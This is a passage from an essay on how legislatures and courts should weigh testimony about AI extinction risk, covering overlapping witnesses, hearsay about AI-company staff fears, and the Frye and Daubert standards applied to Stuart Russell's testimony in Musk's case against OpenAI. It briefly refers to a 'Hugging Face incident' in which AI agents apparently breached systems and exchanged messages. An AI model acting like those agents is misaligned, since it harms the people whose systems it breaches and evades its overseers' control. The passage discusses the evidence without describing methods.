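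The evidence from the Senate and city council hearings partly overlaps because Kokotajlo testified at both. He told senators that the science of aligning AI was "more like psychology than engineering" and that companies might be applying "duct tape that will fall off later". Five days later he told the council the same things in nearly the same words. A count of alarmed witnesses should include him only once.

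Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo also all drew lessons from the Hugging Face incident, as did the UN panel in its September brief. What outsiders know about the incident comes largely from the companies involved and a few investigations, including METR's. If METR had misread the agents' messages, several apparently separate warnings would all be wrong. Coxon and Kokotajlo both blamed a culture of "move fast and break things". The phrase is an old Silicon Valley slogan, so their shared use of it doesn't show that they coordinated, but they worked at the same company and may have formed their views in the same conversations.

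Some of the same people and events featured in a private briefing that Senator Bernie Sanders was due to host for senators from both parties on 16 September. Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra were to give an hour of presentations. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported beforehand that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta would speak. Hinton had long warned of extinction, Tegmark's institute had published the pause letter, and Cotra had investigated the Hugging Face breach and previously worked for Open Philanthropy. Senators may have learned a lot from them, but the announcement shows only whom Sanders chose, which is not evidence of what other experts think.

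### What colleagues are said to believe

Coxon's most influential claim, which he made in writing when he resigned, was that "the people building AI" sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers who sound calm in the press express fear in private. If he is right, the companies' public statements understate the alarm inside them, as do surveys that miss frontier employees.

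Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team on supervising AI systems, wrote in a personal post quoted in TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026): "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, says this public support from current staff sets the resignation apart from earlier ones. The support strengthens Coxon's testimony because current employees could expect colleagues to contradict them if they had badly misdescribed the office, and they had more to lose than he did.

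But all three were describing one workplace. Anthropic was founded by people who worried about AI safety and tends to attract others who do, so its staff are not a fair sample of "the people building AI". The headlines also omitted a reservation in Coxon's own thread. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reports that he wrote that at OpenAI, "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". It is hard to see how those people could also earnestly believe that their work may kill everyone by 2030.

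A colleague who says "could" may think the chance is 1% or 60%. In his endorsement, Hubinger gave a longer period than Coxon did and added that he considered the risk from present models low. He was worried about a future superintelligence produced by AI systems that improve themselves.

Each retelling is another chance for error. KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* reported that Hubinger put the chance *under* 10%, which reverses his meaning and probably came from misreading the ">" in his post. Anyone can correct that mistake because his post is public, but nobody can check Coxon's memory of an executive's private remark in the same way. The executive is unnamed and has no chance to say that he was joking or thinking of a different danger.

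Anonymous surveys of the companies' staff would settle most of this. A council with the power to subpoena executives could ask each company whether it has ever polled its staff about catastrophic risk, and request the results. Until such figures exist, Coxon's claim is good evidence that serious fear is common among the people he knew, but it is little help in estimating how common that fear is in the industry.

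### What a court would ask

American courts apply separate rules to the three kinds of testimony. An ordinary witness can testify only from personal knowledge. The rule against hearsay generally excludes testimony that repeats what somebody else said, though it has many exceptions. An expert may give opinions, including about the future, but the judge can first examine whether those opinions have a sound basis.

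The older rule for admitting expert testimony comes from *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 murder case. The defendant wanted the jury to hear about a test meant to detect lies from changes in blood pressure. The appeals court refused, holding that an expert could rely on a scientific method in court only if it had gained "general acceptance" in its field, which is a kind of consensus.

In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced this test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Judges now decide for themselves whether the expert's reasoning is reliable. The court suggested they consider whether the theory can be or has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often the method gives wrong results, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. These factors are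 not a rigid checklist. Some states, including New York, still follow Frye.

A numerical forecast of extinction would do badly on either test. Experts don't generally accept any method for producing one, nobody can check it in time to benefit, and its error rate is unknown. Painter's account of the Hugging Face agents would do much better, because it describes records that another investigator could examine using the same method. Coxon's remarks about unchecked code would not need an expert test.

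Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI brought the question into court. OpenAI accepted Russell's academic credentials but argued before the trial that his opinions lacked adequate scientific authority and were only his personal views, according to Local News Matters. The judge said she would probably allow his testimony. OpenAI's lawyer then asked her to at least exclude the claim that human-level AI might threaten humanity's existence. Russell had put that risk at 1 to 3% a year for ten years, or about 10 to 26% over the decade. The lawyer said the figure had no scientific basis and might prejudice jurors by making them worry about their own families.

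The outcome is less well documented. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reported on 30 April that the judge had barred Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe, but the article misstates the surname of the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* describes Russell telling jurors about cybersecurity threats and misaligned AI, which is consistent with such a limit.

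Even if the report is right, the court did not rule that forecasts of extinction fail Daubert. The Daubert motion named in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) concerned Musk's damages expert. A judge may also exclude a sound opinion because it is irrelevant to the dispute or would inflame the jury. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May, but its verdict has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

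Legislative hearings have no equivalent of these tests. A chair may refuse to invite someone, but nobody rules on whether a witness's method is reliable, and a forecast enters the transcript on the same terms as an eyewitness account. Some of this difference is justified, because a court must reach a verdict about particular people, often through jurors who can't do their own research. A committee can recall a witness, commission a study or wait for better evidence.

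Applying Frye to committee testimony would also exclude the people a legislature may most need to hear early. In 1984, gastroenterologists did not generally accept Barry Marshall's theory that bacteria cause ulcers, so he would have failed the test. But he could have explained his experiment to a committee and said what result would prove him wrong. A committee can ask anyone who gives it a probability of extinction to do the same.
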